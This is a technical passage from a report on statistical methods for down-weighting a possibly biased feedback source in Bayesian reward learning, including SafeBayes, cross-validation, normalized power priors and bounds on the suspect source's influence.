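For each weight, SafeBayes starts from the prior, scores its prediction of the first observation, updates on that observation with the tempered likelihood, scores its prediction of the second, and so on. The score is the average loss of individual values of φ drawn from the posterior, whereas ordinary cross-validation averages their predictions first and then takes the loss. When the model is wrong, a mixture of values can predict well even though each value predicts badly. Such a mixture scores badly under SafeBayes, which therefore favours weights at which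 the posterior concentrates on a single good value.

Leave-one-out cross-validation requires one fit for every observation at every weight. Zafar and Nicholls call this infeasible with hundreds or thousands of data points when a single fit can take hours.

With two sources, the natural version of the rule goes through the trusted labels in order and includes all the suspect labels, tempered, from the start. In the one-weight example, a weight of about 0.05 minimises the expected score and gives a mean squared error of 0.165, slightly worse than the 0.160 from discarding the suspect source. The rule sets the weight too high because it also penalises a wide posterior, and when few trusted labels have arrived, only the suspect source can narrow the posterior.

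### Matching information

Two other rules give a formula for η and need only one fit. Holmes and Walker (2017) choose the weight at which the expected gain in information from prior to posterior matches what ordinary Bayes would gain if the model were right. Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2019) match the spread of the tempered posterior to the real variability of the estimate. For a single parameter, the second rule is

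$$\eta=\frac{J}{I},$$

where $J$ is the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the closest-fit value and $I$ is the variance of its slope. The two are equal when the model is right. If the real standard deviation of the readings is 3 and the model assumes 1, then $J=1$ and $I=9$, and the rule gives 1/9, which is the correct weight for understated noise.

With several parameters, one exponent can't match a whole covariance matrix, so the rule can only match it approximately. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) derives a family of approximate rules that includes Lyddon and colleagues' rule. Another rule in the family sets the weight to the sum of the diagonal entries of $J$ divided by that of $I$. It never gives a higher weight than Lyddon and colleagues' rule, so its intervals are less likely to be too narrow.

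All these rules compare the suspect source with its own closest-fit value, and a shared bias moves that value without changing $J$ or $I$. In the one-weight example they return η = 1. When the data are repeated comparisons of one pair, the Bradley–Terry model can match any win rate exactly, so $J$ always equals $I$ and the rule gives 1 whether the win rate reflects a real preference, a bias or a wrong rationality coefficient β. Information matching can correct a misjudged noise level in direct readings, but it can't determine how far to distrust a biased source.

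### Calibrating coverage

Syring and Martin (2019) tune η so that the learner's 95% regions contain the true value about 95% of the time. Their procedure resamples the data with replacement many times (the bootstrap), computes a 95% region from each resample, and finds the share of regions that contain the estimate from the original data. It lowers η if that share is below 95%, raises η if it is above, and repeats. Wu and Martin compared four methods and found that only this method gave well-calibrated regions in general.

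Each candidate weight needs a posterior for every resample, which takes a lot of computation when each posterior needs MCMC. Onizuka adds that the selected weight depends on the chosen interval level, so a designer who wants both 80% and 95% intervals may get two different posteriors for the same model.

For a reward learner, the more serious difficulty is that the regions are calibrated for the value on which the tempered posterior settles, which may not be the reward people want. In the one-weight example, the bootstrap finds correct coverage both at η = 1, where the intervals cover the value 0.89, and at η = 0, where they cover the truth, so it gives no basis for choosing between the two weights.

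Checking how often the 95% interval contains the true reward would work for choosing η. The interval contains the true value of φ 95% of the time at η = 0.02, 73% at η = 0.1 and almost never at η = 1. But this check needs tasks with known rewards, such as those designers use to calibrate β, and the suspect source must have the same bias on those tasks as on the real one.

Wu and Martin also calibrate predictions of the next observation by putting the exponent on the model's predictive density. This can widen the predicted range of a person's next answer, but it leaves the posterior, and so the belief about φ, unchanged.

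### Predictive checks

A posterior predictive check asks whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. Zafar and Nicholls turn it into a rule for choosing η:

1. Fit the tempered posterior at one weight and draw many parameter values from it.
2. Simulate a full dataset from each draw, using the ordinary, untempered model, and compute its log-likelihood at that draw.
3. Compute the log-likelihood of the real data at the posterior mean.
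4. Reject the weight if fewer than 10% of the simulated values fall below the real one.
5. Choose the lowest weight that passes.

Lowering η makes the model follow the data less closely, and the rule stops lowering it before the fit becomes implausibly poor. The rule needs only one fit per weight. In all the paper's word-meaning examples, the chosen weight predicted better than ordinary Bayes. The paper calls the work exploratory, offers no guarantees and says that examples where the rule fails are easy to construct.

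In a short preprint, *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, Le (2026) found a whole class of such examples among linear models with normal noise. When the noise level is known and the prior is flat, neither the posterior mean nor the distribution of the simulated log-likelihoods depends on η, so the proportion in step 4 is the same at every weight, and the check either passes them all or rejects them all. When the noise level is unknown and has a standard uninformative prior, the proportion varies with η but doesn't depend on the data, so anyone could work out the chosen weight before collecting any. That weight is usually the lowest on the grid. In simulations with 80 observations, the resulting 90% prediction intervals covered 97–99% of new data and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from held-out selection.

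This exact result doesn't hold for two sources. Le notes that an informative prior restores some dependence on η, and the trusted data act as an informative prior for the suspect source. In the one-weight example, lowering η moves the estimate from 0.89 towards 0, away from the suspect readings, so the result of the check on those readings changes with η. If the readings' scatter has its expected value, the lowest weight that passes the check is about 0.11.

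A weight of 0.11 has a mean squared error of 0.27, well above the 0.16 from discarding the source. To pass the check, φ must stay close enough to the suspect readings to explain them, which is the wrong requirement when they are biased. Le similarly warns that the restored dependence reflects tension between prior and data and doesn't detect misspecification. Running the check on the trusted readings doesn't help either, because they fit best with no suspect data. The lowest weight on the grid therefore passes whenever any weight does, and the rule always discards the source.

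### When the weight stops mattering

McLatchie and colleagues raise a different objection, to choosing a weight by predictive accuracy. As an earlier section described, they proved that with enough data every fixed positive weight predicts almost equally well, so the score has no clear peak. Their proof assumes that the posterior settles on one closest-fit value, whatever the weight. That holds for one source. With two sources, the posterior settles on the φ that minimises

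$$n_Z\,\mathrm{KL}_Z(\phi)+\eta\,n_Y\,\mathrm{KL}_Y(\phi),$$

where $n_Z$ and $n_Y$ are the numbers of labels and each KL term is a source's divergence per label from its model at φ. When the sources disagree, changing η moves this minimum.

In the one-weight example, different weights continue to give different estimates as both sources grow in proportion. The log-probability lost on each new trusted reading, compared with knowing the true φ, settles at 0.099 for η = 1, 0.025 for η = 0.1 and 0.002 for η = 0.02. Because these differences persist, more data make them easier to measure.

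In some cases, the choice of weight again hardly matters. If the suspect source has no bias, every weight leads to the same value of φ. The same happens if only the trusted dataset grows, because it eventually outweighs the suspect data at any weight. If the learner models the bias with a separate parameter θ, enough trusted data also bring φ to its true value at every weight.

If only the suspect source grows, every fixed positive weight leads to the same wrong estimate. Weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 would then score about the same on held-out trusted feedback, even though a weight of 0 would predict it much better. The grid should therefore include 0 and positive weights small enough that the whole suspect source counts for only one or two labels.

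In simulations with few observations, McLatchie and colleagues found that cross-validation mostly chose a weight of zero or an infinitely large one. That finding carries over here. With 25 trusted readings and a suspect bias of 0.2, cross-validation on the trusted readings picks full weight in about six out of ten datasets, although the best weight is 0.33. It therefore needs some protection against chance variation in those readings.

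### A recipe for trusted comparisons

The closest published procedure comes from medicine and economics, where researchers combine a small randomised experiment with a large observational dataset that may be biased. *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) minimises a weighted sum of the losses on the two datasets. It splits only the experimental data into folds, uses all the observational data in every fit, and chooses the weight whose fitted model best predicts the held-out experimental results.

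They tested the method on a well-known study of a job-training programme. The experiment put the programme's effect on yearly earnings at about \$1,800, but replacing the experimental control group with people from a national survey gave an estimate of −\$15,200. Cross-validation gave the survey data almost no weight when the analysis did not adjust for differences between the groups. Adjusting for people's backgrounds raised the average weight to 0.77. The method thus responded to how useful the suspect data were, without being given the size of their bias.

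For a reward learner with trusted comparisons, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Set the grid by the number of labels for which the suspect source should count. For 50 suspect labels, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 25 and 50 give η = 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.
2. Split the trusted comparisons into five folds. Keep repeated answers about the same pair of trajectories in one fold, so that the learner can't score well by remembering them. If the reward should hold for new people, keep each person's answers together too.
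3. For every weight and fold, fit the power posterior to the other four folds and all the suspect labels. Record the negative log of the probability that it gives to each held-out answer.
4. Average these losses over all the trusted comparisons and find the weight with the lowest average.
5. For every other weight, take the difference in loss from the best weight, answer by answer. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of comparisons.
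6. Treat a weight as tied with the best if its average loss is within one standard error. Choose the lowest tied weight, and refit with all the trusted comparisons.

Testing the seven weights with five folds takes 35 fits, which can run in parallel. The standard error is approximate because the folds share most of their training data. The tie-break favours low weights because trusting a source too much can do far more harm than trusting it too little, as the formula for the best weight showed.

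For example, suppose the trusted source is 100 comparisons, each with reward gap φ. The true value of φ is 0, so people's answers split evenly. The suspect source is still the 50 readings that are too high by 1. The results below are expected values, and any one dataset would vary around them.

| Weight η | Estimate of φ in each fold | Held-out loss | Difference from best | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
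| 0 | 0 | 0.699 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.699 | best | |
| 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.699 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.702 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.710 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.733 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.757 | 0.058 | 0.033 |

Even 100 comparisons rule out only the two highest weights. The other five are tied, so the rule sets the weight to 0, which discards the source. Here the resulting mean squared error is 0.040, only slightly above the 0.039 that the best weight would give.

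When the reward has a single unknown weight, the tie-break discards the suspect source unless the two sources' estimates differ by no more than about three-quarters of the trusted estimate's standard error. This strict rule is sensible if the trusted source alone gives an acceptable reward. If it doesn't, the designer should skip the tie-break and use the best-scoring weight for the suspect source, because discarding that source would leave the learner with too little information.

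### How many trusted labels the choice needs

For a single reward weight, a short calculation shows how well the best-scoring weight does. Let $s^2$ again be the variance of the trusted estimate, $v$ that of the suspect estimate and $b$ the bias. Let $d$ be the observed difference between the two estimates. Leave-one-out cross-validation on the trusted data gives the suspect source a share of the combined estimate of roughly

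$$\hat w\approx\frac{s^2}{d^2},$$

up to the share it has at full weight. The best share is $s^2/(s^2+b^2+v)$, and $s^2+b^2+v$ is the average value of $d^2$. Cross-validation has in effect replaced this average with the one value that it happened to observe. If the two estimates agree by luck, it trusts the suspect source too much.

A trusted comparison between options of nearly equal reward, with β = 1, carries as much information as one trusted reading with standard deviation 2. The example's 25 trusted readings can therefore stand for 25 such comparisons. The approximate mean squared errors are then:

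| Suspect bias | Full weight | Discard | Best-scoring weight | Best possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

With 25 trusted labels, the selected weight beats both discarding the untrusted source and giving it full weight only when the bias is close to 0.42, where those two defaults do equally well. Its main benefit is that, whatever the bias, its error is at most about one and a half times the error from discarding, whereas the error from full weight has no upper limit.

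The number of trusted labels needed to beat full weight depends on the bias. A bias of 1, which turns an even choice into a 73% preference, requires only a handful. A bias of 0.42 (a 60% preference) requires about 18, and a bias of 0.2 (55%) requires about 120. A designer who expects a small bias and has fewer labels than this should keep the weight that the best-weight formula gives for that bias.

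Discarding the suspect source is harder to beat. The selected weight has a lower error only while the bias is less than about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the difference between the two estimates. With a bias of 0.42, this holds up to about 36 trusted labels. Beyond that, the trusted source is so precise that occasional chance agreement between the sources adds more error than the suspect source's data removes.

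This changes when the reward has several weights, because the learner can then compare the sources on all of them at once. If there are at least four weights and the trusted data measure them all equally well, the same calculation shows that the selected η has a lower total error than discarding the untrusted data, whatever the size of the bias. The estimate of an individual weight can still be worse. These results rest on normal approximations, not on experiments with reward learners.

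Yang and colleagues' simulations show a similar pattern for a single treatment effect. Their method was the most accurate for biases up to about 0.5 with 50 experimental samples, but only up to about 0.1 with 1,000. Very large biases did no harm with 1,000 samples, because the method always gave the observational data zero weight. With 50, it occasionally gave them a small positive weight, and these rare mistakes were large enough to raise the average error noticeably. A designer who has few trusted labels and suspects a very large bias should therefore cap the weight in advance or leave the source out.

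## Putting a prior on the weight and learning it

A Bayesian learner can treat the tempering weight η like any other unknown, giving it a prior and updating on the data. Doing this directly with the tempered likelihood fails for comparisons, because that likelihood always peaks at η = 0. Medical statisticians avoid this problem with a method that builds on the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced for clinical trials in *Power prior distributions for regression models* (2000). Patients from an earlier trial are the suspect source $Y$, and those in the current trial are the trusted source $Z$.

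When the weight is unknown, Ibrahim and Chen multiply the power prior by a prior $p(\eta)$, usually a beta distribution. Beta(p, q) covers the range from 0 to 1 and has mean p/(p + q), and Beta(1, 1) is uniform. In this joint power prior, the earlier trial alone shifts the belief about η, before the learner has anything to compare it with. Duan, Ye and Smith (2006) fixed this with the normalized power prior:

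$$p(\phi,\eta\mid Y)=\frac{p(\phi)\,p(Y\mid\phi)^{\eta}}{c(\eta)}\,p(\eta),\qquad c(\eta)=\int p(\phi)\,p(Y\mid\phi)^{\eta}\,d\phi.$$

The first factor is now a proper distribution over φ for every η, so η keeps its prior distribution until trusted data arrive. For any given η, the power posterior is the same as before, because $c(\eta)$ doesn't depend on φ.

### Why the constant matters

Multiplying a likelihood by a number that doesn't involve the parameters should not affect inference. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that it does under the joint power prior. Suppose option A won 73 of 100 suspect comparisons with option B, and 73 of 100 trusted ones. The learner could record the suspect answers in order or only the total number of wins. The likelihood of the total is about $2\times10^{24}$ times larger, because that many orderings contain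 73 wins, but the order is irrelevant to the reward gap.

Raising the likelihood to the power η also raises this constant to the power η, which favours high weights. With flat priors on the gap and on η, the joint power prior gives an average weight of 0.02 from the ordered answers and 0.29 from the total. The normalized version gives about 0.58 in both cases, because the constant also appears in $c(\eta)$ and cancels.

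Computing $c(\eta)$ takes extra work because it is an integral over every possible reward function and changes with each weight the sampler visits. Carvalho and Ibrahim (2020), in *On the normalized power prior*, estimate it at a modest number of weights and interpolate. Ye and colleagues show that $\log c(\eta)$ can be computed from ordinary tempered fits to the suspect data, by averaging the log-likelihood of those data under each fit and integrating that average over weights from 0 to $\eta$. They advise placing more weights near 0, where the curve bends most.

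### What one difference can reveal

With direct normal readings and a flat prior on φ, the learned weight has a simple form. Let $s^2$ and $v$ again be the variances of the trusted and suspect means, and let $d$ be the difference between those means. Then

$$p(\eta\mid Z,Y)\;\propto\;p(\eta)\,N\!\left(d;\;0,\;s^2+\frac{v}{\eta}\right),$$

where $N(d;0,V)$ is the normal density at $d$ with mean 0 and variance $V$. All the evidence about η comes from the single number $d$, however many labels went into each mean. The learner is in effect estimating a variance from one draw.

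Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2023), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, derive the posterior for the weight $\eta$ when the sources agree perfectly ($d=0$). If the trusted source grows much larger than the suspect one, the normal density becomes proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$. A Beta(p, q) prior then becomes Beta(p + 1/2, q), so the mean rises only from 0.5 to 0.6 under a uniform prior. If the two sources grow in proportion, the mean ends lower, at 0.58 when they are equally precise.

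In one example, two trials compared two drugs for a gut infection. They estimated log risk ratios of 0.16 and 0.15, both with standard error 0.06, yet the posterior on the weight barely differed from its uniform prior.

Learning the weight loses a moderate amount of precision about φ. If the suspect source in the one-weight example had no bias and the two means agreed exactly, the learned weight would average 0.54. The standard deviation of φ would be 0.20, compared with 0.13 for full pooling and 0.40 for discarding the source.

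Disagreement has a much stronger effect in large samples. In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) prove that if the estimates differ by any fixed amount and both datasets grow in proportion, the weight goes to zero. Their proof covers generalized linear models, including Bradley–Terry comparisons with a linear reward, which are a logistic regression on feature differences.

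The learned weight should go to zero when the difference is a bias, because the best weight also falls as labels accumulate. With a uniform prior, the learned weight ends up near $3v/d^2$, about three times the best weight. The difficulty arises in smaller or unbalanced samples, as the one-weight example shows with its bias of 1 and uniform prior on η.

| Trusted readings | Suspect readings | Best weight | Average learned weight | Estimate of φ (truth 0) |
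|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| 250 | 500 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 500 | 0.002 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

In the first row, the trusted mean is too imprecise for a difference of 1 to be strong evidence against high weights. In the last row, only the suspect source has more data, and the learned weight has moved back towards its prior mean of 0.5. This could easily happen in reward learning when suspect labels are cheap, as labels written by a language model are.

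The uniform prior causes much of this failure. Under the equivalence with a shared random bias, a weight of η corresponds to a bias variance of $\tau^2=v(1/\eta-1)$. A uniform prior on η therefore puts the median of τ at $\sqrt{v}$, which is 0.14 for 50 suspect readings and 0.045 for 500. A designer who uses this prior implicitly assumes that a source is less biased when it supplies more readings.

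Pawel and colleagues call the limit under perfect agreement undesirable. Shen and colleagues call that view misguided, because we could be certain that the weight is 1 only if we could prove from two datasets that they are interchangeable. They also show that, for normal data, perfect agreement always puts more probability on high weights than any disagreement would. The formula uses the evidence correctly, but there is very little of it, so a learned weight of 0.6 is not a sign that something is wrong with the source.

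A reward with several weights provides more evidence about η, since the sources can agree or disagree on each weight. Shen and colleagues find that with $k$ parameters and two equally informative, perfectly matching datasets, the prior on η is multiplied by $(\eta/(1+\eta))^{k/2}$. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean of η is 0.58 for one reward weight, 0.80 for ten and about 0.96 for a hundred. An appendix by Pawel and colleagues gives the one-parameter formula for any $k$, but their expression for the normal model implies the power $k/2$.

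The same η still applies to every reward weight. Suppose there are ten weights, each measured as in the example, and the suspect source is biased by 1 on speed alone. With typical sampling noise, the most probable η is about 0.17. This is the best single compromise, but it leaves the estimate for speed too high by 0.57.

### Many annotators and many kinds of source

Many annotators help if each has a separate bias, because the learner can then estimate how much bias varies between annotators. Even if the learner knew each bias exactly, its estimate of the variance would have a relative standard error of 141% with one annotator and 32% with twenty.

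The twenty sources can help estimate a common variance only if the model links their weights. Ye and colleagues describe the simpler version, in which each dataset has its own exponent with an independent prior. The learner then judges each source mostly by how much that source disagrees with the others, and $c$ becomes a function of all the exponents. With five sources and ten grid points for each, the learner would need 100,000 values of $c$.

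*Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models* links the weights by deriving them all from a single variance between datasets. The posterior for φ then exactly matches that of a hierarchical model. Larger datasets receive lower weights per label, which is appropriate if all the labels in a dataset share one bias.

The paper compares the two versions in simulations with 30 current readings and two older datasets. When the older datasets agreed with each other but not with the current data, the linked version discounted both almost completely, and the independent version much less. When only one of them conflicted with the current data, the independent version distinguished the two better. This suggests linking the weights of annotators who do the same job, but giving demonstrations and ratings separate weights, since one can be badly biased while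 the other is fine.

Extra annotators don't help with a bias they all share. If twenty people drive more aggressively than they want to be driven, comparing them with each other shows only how their aggression varies. The bias they share appears only in the difference between the group and the trusted source, which is again one number. The same applies to several kinds of feedback if one mistake, such as an omitted reward feature, distorts all of them.

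### Choosing a prior that does some work

When the data contain little information about η, its prior has a large influence. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with a lupus drug tested on 92 children, using older data from 1,125 adults. They measured the benefit as a log odds ratio, where 0 means no effect.

| Prior on η | Prior mean | Estimated benefit for children | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
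| Beta(1, 10) | 0.09 | 0.44 | −0.13 to 1.00 |
| Beta(2, 5), chosen for squared error | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.04 to 0.89 |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.12 to 0.83 |
| Beta(5.5, 5.5), chosen for divergence | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.15 to 0.79 |
| Beta(10, 1) | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.24 to 0.71 |

The estimate barely changes, but whether the interval excludes zero depends on the prior. *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models* analyses the same trial with the adults split into their two original studies. The linked version gave average weights of 0.53 and 0.52, with intervals from 0.05 to 0.98, so the data provided almost no information about the weights.

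Two rows of the table use priors that Shen and colleagues optimised, each under a different criterion. Both criteria use two hypothetical cases, one in which the sources agree perfectly and one in which they differ by the most the designer would tolerate. The divergence criterion selects the beta prior whose posterior for η comes closest to Beta(10, 1) in the first case and Beta(1, 10) in the second. The squared-error criterion selects the prior that minimises the average error in φ across the two cases.

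In simulations with 30 readings from each source, the squared-error prior gave 5% to 12% less error than a uniform prior, averaged over the two cases for which it was optimised. The divergence criterion favoured more borrowing than the squared-error criterion in the lupus trial and less in a melanoma trial, where the old and new results conflicted.

A prior on τ, the typical size of the source's bias, would help more in the one-weight example. Suppose τ has a half-normal prior with scale 1 (the positive half of a standard normal curve). With 25 trusted readings, the estimate of φ is 0.26 with either 50 or 500 suspect readings, compared with 0.64 and 0.91 under the uniform prior on η. The prior on τ doesn't change with the number of readings, so the implied weight falls as they accumulate.

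Pawel and colleagues also suggest fixing η at a guide value based on outside knowledge of how similar the sources are. This avoids estimating η from data that lack the information to determine it, but someone has to supply the outside knowledge.

Their other suggestion is empirical Bayes, an approach by Gravestock and Held that takes the single η under which the trusted data are most probable. In the normal case, the formula is

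$$\hat\eta=\frac{v}{d^2-s^2},$$

with $\hat\eta=1$ whenever $d^2$ is below $s^2+v$. This allows full pooling, and in the one-weight example it gives 0.024, close to the best weight of 0.02. The suspect source's share of the estimate is then $s^2/d^2$, up to its share at full weight, which is also roughly what leave-one-out cross-validation on the trusted data gives. Empirical Bayes therefore has the same weakness when the two estimates agree by luck.

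### Learning the weight from held-out trusted labels

*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* proposes giving η a prior $\rho(\eta)$ and updating it on held-out data from a source whose model is right. A reward learner would fit the power posterior $p_\eta(\phi)$ to the suspect labels and some of the trusted ones, and hold back the other trusted labels, $y_1,\dots,y_J$. There are two ways to score a weight on them:

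$$\text{pooled:}\quad \rho(\eta)\int p_\eta(\phi)\prod_{j=1}^{J}p(y_j\mid\phi)\,d\phi,\qquad \text{product:}\quad \rho(\eta)\prod_{j=1}^{J}\int p_\eta(\phi)\,p(y_j\mid\phi)\,d\phi.$$

The pooled version scores the held-out labels jointly, so earlier labels help predict later ones. The product version predicts each label separately, using only the training data.

The pooled version has the same form as the normalized power prior and the same limitation. Once there are enough held-out labels to determine φ, more labels add no information about η. The only evidence about η is then the density of each power posterior at that value of φ. In the one-weight example, with a uniform prior on η and unlimited held-out readings, the posterior on η still spreads from 0 to about 0.2.

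The product version avoids this limit because it only has to learn which weight best predicts the next trusted label, not how much sources differ in general. Every held-out label provides a score for each candidate weight. The width of the posterior for η shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{J}$, or $1/J$ if the best weight is exactly 0.

It still needs many trusted labels. In the example, 25 additional held-out readings would typically favour a weight of 0.02 over full weight by about 11 to 1, but would favour it over a weight of 0.1 by less than 2 to 1. The product version is also a form of generalized Bayes, with prediction error as the loss and a weight of one, so the width of its posterior for η depends on that choice of weight.

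The main advantage over ordinary cross-validation is the prior. When there are few held-out labels, a prior that favours low weights can stop a chance match between the sources from giving the untrusted source full weight. The method can also learn several settings together, and the paper's best simulation results came from learning η along with a second setting that controls how robust the loss is to outliers.

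One simulation had 30 trusted readings and 60 suspect ones, and about a tenth of the suspect readings were outliers. As the number of held-out readings grew, the product posterior narrowed and the pooled one stayed wide, as the theory predicts. Across the simulations, semi-modular posteriors with learned settings generally predicted new data better than either the cut or the pooled posterior. On a large text-analysis problem, the method chose settings at or near the best available. Like the clinical trials, these tests did not involve a reward learner.

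After choosing η, the paper returns the held-out data to the training set and refits, assuming the same weight still suits the larger dataset. The best-weight formula supports this assumption as long as only trusted labels are added.

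## What is guaranteed and what is not

For comparisons and linear rewards, the harm that the suspect source can still do once its weight is chosen has a simple limit. This limit depends on the weight multiplied by the number of suspect labels, not on the weight alone.

### A cap on the suspect source's influence

A fixed weight above zero does not limit the source's total influence, which grows with every label. In the one-weight example, 25 trusted readings put φ at 0 with precision 6.25. Suppose the suspect source consists of comparisons between two options, A and B, whose reward gap is φ. The options are equally good, but people share a bias towards A. The designer sets β = 1 and keeps the weight η at 0.02 as comparisons accumulate.

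| Suspect comparisons | They count as | Estimate if 73% favour A | Estimate if all favour A | Cap (derived below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.77 | 1.97 | 16 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.97 | 3.73 | 160 |

With a 73% win rate, the estimate approaches 1, the gap that those answers imply. If every answer favours A, it grows without limit.

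The cap comes from comparing slopes. Let $x$ be the features of the option that the person chose minus those of the option they rejected, and suppose $x$ is never longer than $B$. The log-likelihood of the answer is $\log\sigma(\beta\phi\cdot x)$, and its slope with respect to φ is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\phi\cdot x)\,x.$$

The logistic factor lies between 0 and 1, so one answer can push on φ with a force of at most $\beta B$, and $m$ tempered answers with at most $\eta m\beta B$. The trusted source pushes back. If its log-posterior has curvature of at least λ in every direction, its slope is zero at its own peak $\hat\phi_Z$ and grows by at least λ for each unit of distance from there. At the combined peak $\hat\phi_\eta$ the two forces cancel, so

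$$\|\hat\phi_\eta-\hat\phi_Z\|\;\le\;\frac{\eta m\beta B}{\lambda}.$$

Holding ηm fixed therefore bounds the damage from any suspect answers, including ones that are biased, copied from one another or written to mislead the learner. Standard inequalities for distributions with this much curvature give the same limit for the posterior mean.

A designer can also choose the largest acceptable shift $r$ and set $\eta=\lambda r/(m\beta B)$, or 1 if that is smaller. In the example, to limit the shift from 5,000 comparisons to 0.1, the formula gives $\eta=0.000125$, so the comparisons together count as 0.6 of a label. This is about twice as strict as necessary, because an answer about two equally good options pushes the estimate with only half the maximum force. With Miller and Dunson's weight, $1/(1+m/\alpha)$, the source never counts for more than $\alpha$ labels, so the shift cannot exceed $\alpha\beta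 B/\lambda$.

The bound gets looser as λ, the curvature in the direction that the trusted data determine least well, gets smaller. If no trusted comparison varies a feature, only the prior limits how far suspect comparisons can move that feature's weight, and a flat prior sets no limit. A normal prior with standard deviation 1 gives λ = 1, so suspect comparisons that together count as one label could move the weight by up to 1.

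Trusted comparisons also provide less curvature as reward gaps grow. With β = 1, 25 comparisons with a feature gap of 1 have a total curvature of 6.25 where the options are equally good and 1.1 where the reward gap is 3. λ needs to hold only within the distance the bound allows, so a small cap is easier to justify than a large one.

Other kinds of feedback need their own value of $B$. For a whole-trajectory demonstration, $B$ is the largest distance between the feature vectors of any two possible trajectories. A learner that applies the Boltzmann formula to each action must count actions instead of demonstrations. Direct readings with normal noise have no cap, because the slope grows with the size of the error. If such readings count as one label in the example, a bias of 1 moves the estimate by 0.14 and a bias of 100 moves it by 14. Ratings on a bounded scale keep this effect from growing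 without limit.

### What concentration theorems add

The cap limits the distance from the trusted estimate. Most theorems about tempered posteriors instead describe where the posterior settles as one source supplies more and more data at a given weight. *Bayesian fractional posteriors* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang, 2016) proves that the tempered posterior contracts towards the closest-fit value φ* if the prior puts enough mass nearby. It also shows by counterexample that this condition on the prior is not enough for the ordinary posterior, which needs a further condition on the model's complexity.

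To see why tempering helps, suppose the model is right and compare φ* with a rival value. At full weight, the ratio of the rival's likelihood to that of φ* averages exactly 1 over repeated datasets, however large they are, because the ratio is enormous on a few rare datasets. The average tempered ratio shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows. For example, if A and B are equally good, a rival under which A wins 73% of the time has an average tempered ratio of 0.97 per answer at η = 0.5, or 0.05 after 100 answers. The same holds for every distant rival, so their combined posterior probability is small even if there are many of them. At full weight, a flexible model may contain so many rivals that some fit the data by luck.

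This matters for reward functions of unrestricted shape. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) cites a case in which the ordinary posterior never converges on the truth, while the tempered one converges at a rate of $n^{-1/3}$. Tempering helps little with a linear reward that has only a few weights, because the ordinary posterior normally concentrates anyway. Bhattacharya and colleagues also allow for dependent data, such as Markov processes, which brings the theory closer to the case of a robot that chooses each question based on earlier answers.

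When the model is wrong, the argument still needs the average tempered ratio to be below 1, with the average now taken over the real data. Bhattacharya and colleagues state that this holds if the model family is convex or if φ* lies in the interior of the parameter space. Lying in the interior isn't actually sufficient. Suppose the readings have mean 0 and standard deviation 3, but the model assumes a standard deviation of 1. Then φ* = 0 is an interior point, and the average ratio for a rival φ is

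$$\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\eta\phi^2(9\eta-1)\right),$$

which exceeds 1 whenever η is above 1/9. That is also the correct weight for this degree of understated noise. The posterior still narrows around 0 at higher weights, but this proof doesn't show it.

None of these results brings φ* closer to the reward that people want. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of $\alpha$-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) gives conditions under which, as described earlier for one source, a fixed weight changes the posterior's spread but not its centre in large samples.

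The cap requires a weight proportional to $1/m$, which most of this theory excludes. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, study weights that shrink as a single source grows. They prove that the posterior approaches a normal distribution if the weight shrinks more slowly than $1/n$, and that this fails in general at $1/n$. McLatchie and colleagues' result that the weight hardly affects predictions also extends to shrinking weights, but only if $n\eta$ still grows without limit.

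Ray and colleagues find another threshold for η at $1/\sqrt n$, below which the prior noticeably pulls the posterior mean away from the best-fitting value. With 10,000 readings of standard deviation 1, a standard normal prior and η = 0.01, the readings count as only 100 readings. If their average is 1, the posterior mean is 0.99, a shift as large as the standard error. In a reward learner, the trusted data take the place of the prior, and tempering is meant to produce this pull toward them.

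The designer may end up with these small weights unintentionally. In Ray and colleagues' simulated regressions, the fitted model left out a relevant variable, and cross-validation based on log-probability produced weights that fell roughly as $1/n$, while cross-validation based on squared error produced weights that approached a constant. Normal approximations are therefore risky for a suspect source whose weight falls as fast as $1/n$, although the trusted source's data can still justify them when there is enough of it to dominate the posterior.

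### When the cut posterior is right

A cut sets the cap to zero, so the estimate of φ depends entirely on the trusted source. Frazier and Nott prove that if that source's model is right, the cut posterior concentrates on the true φ, while the pooled posterior concentrates on the closest-fit value, which can differ from the true φ. Both results assume independent draws from one distribution and gross misspecification, meaning that no value of the source parameters θ makes the suspect model match the data at the true φ.

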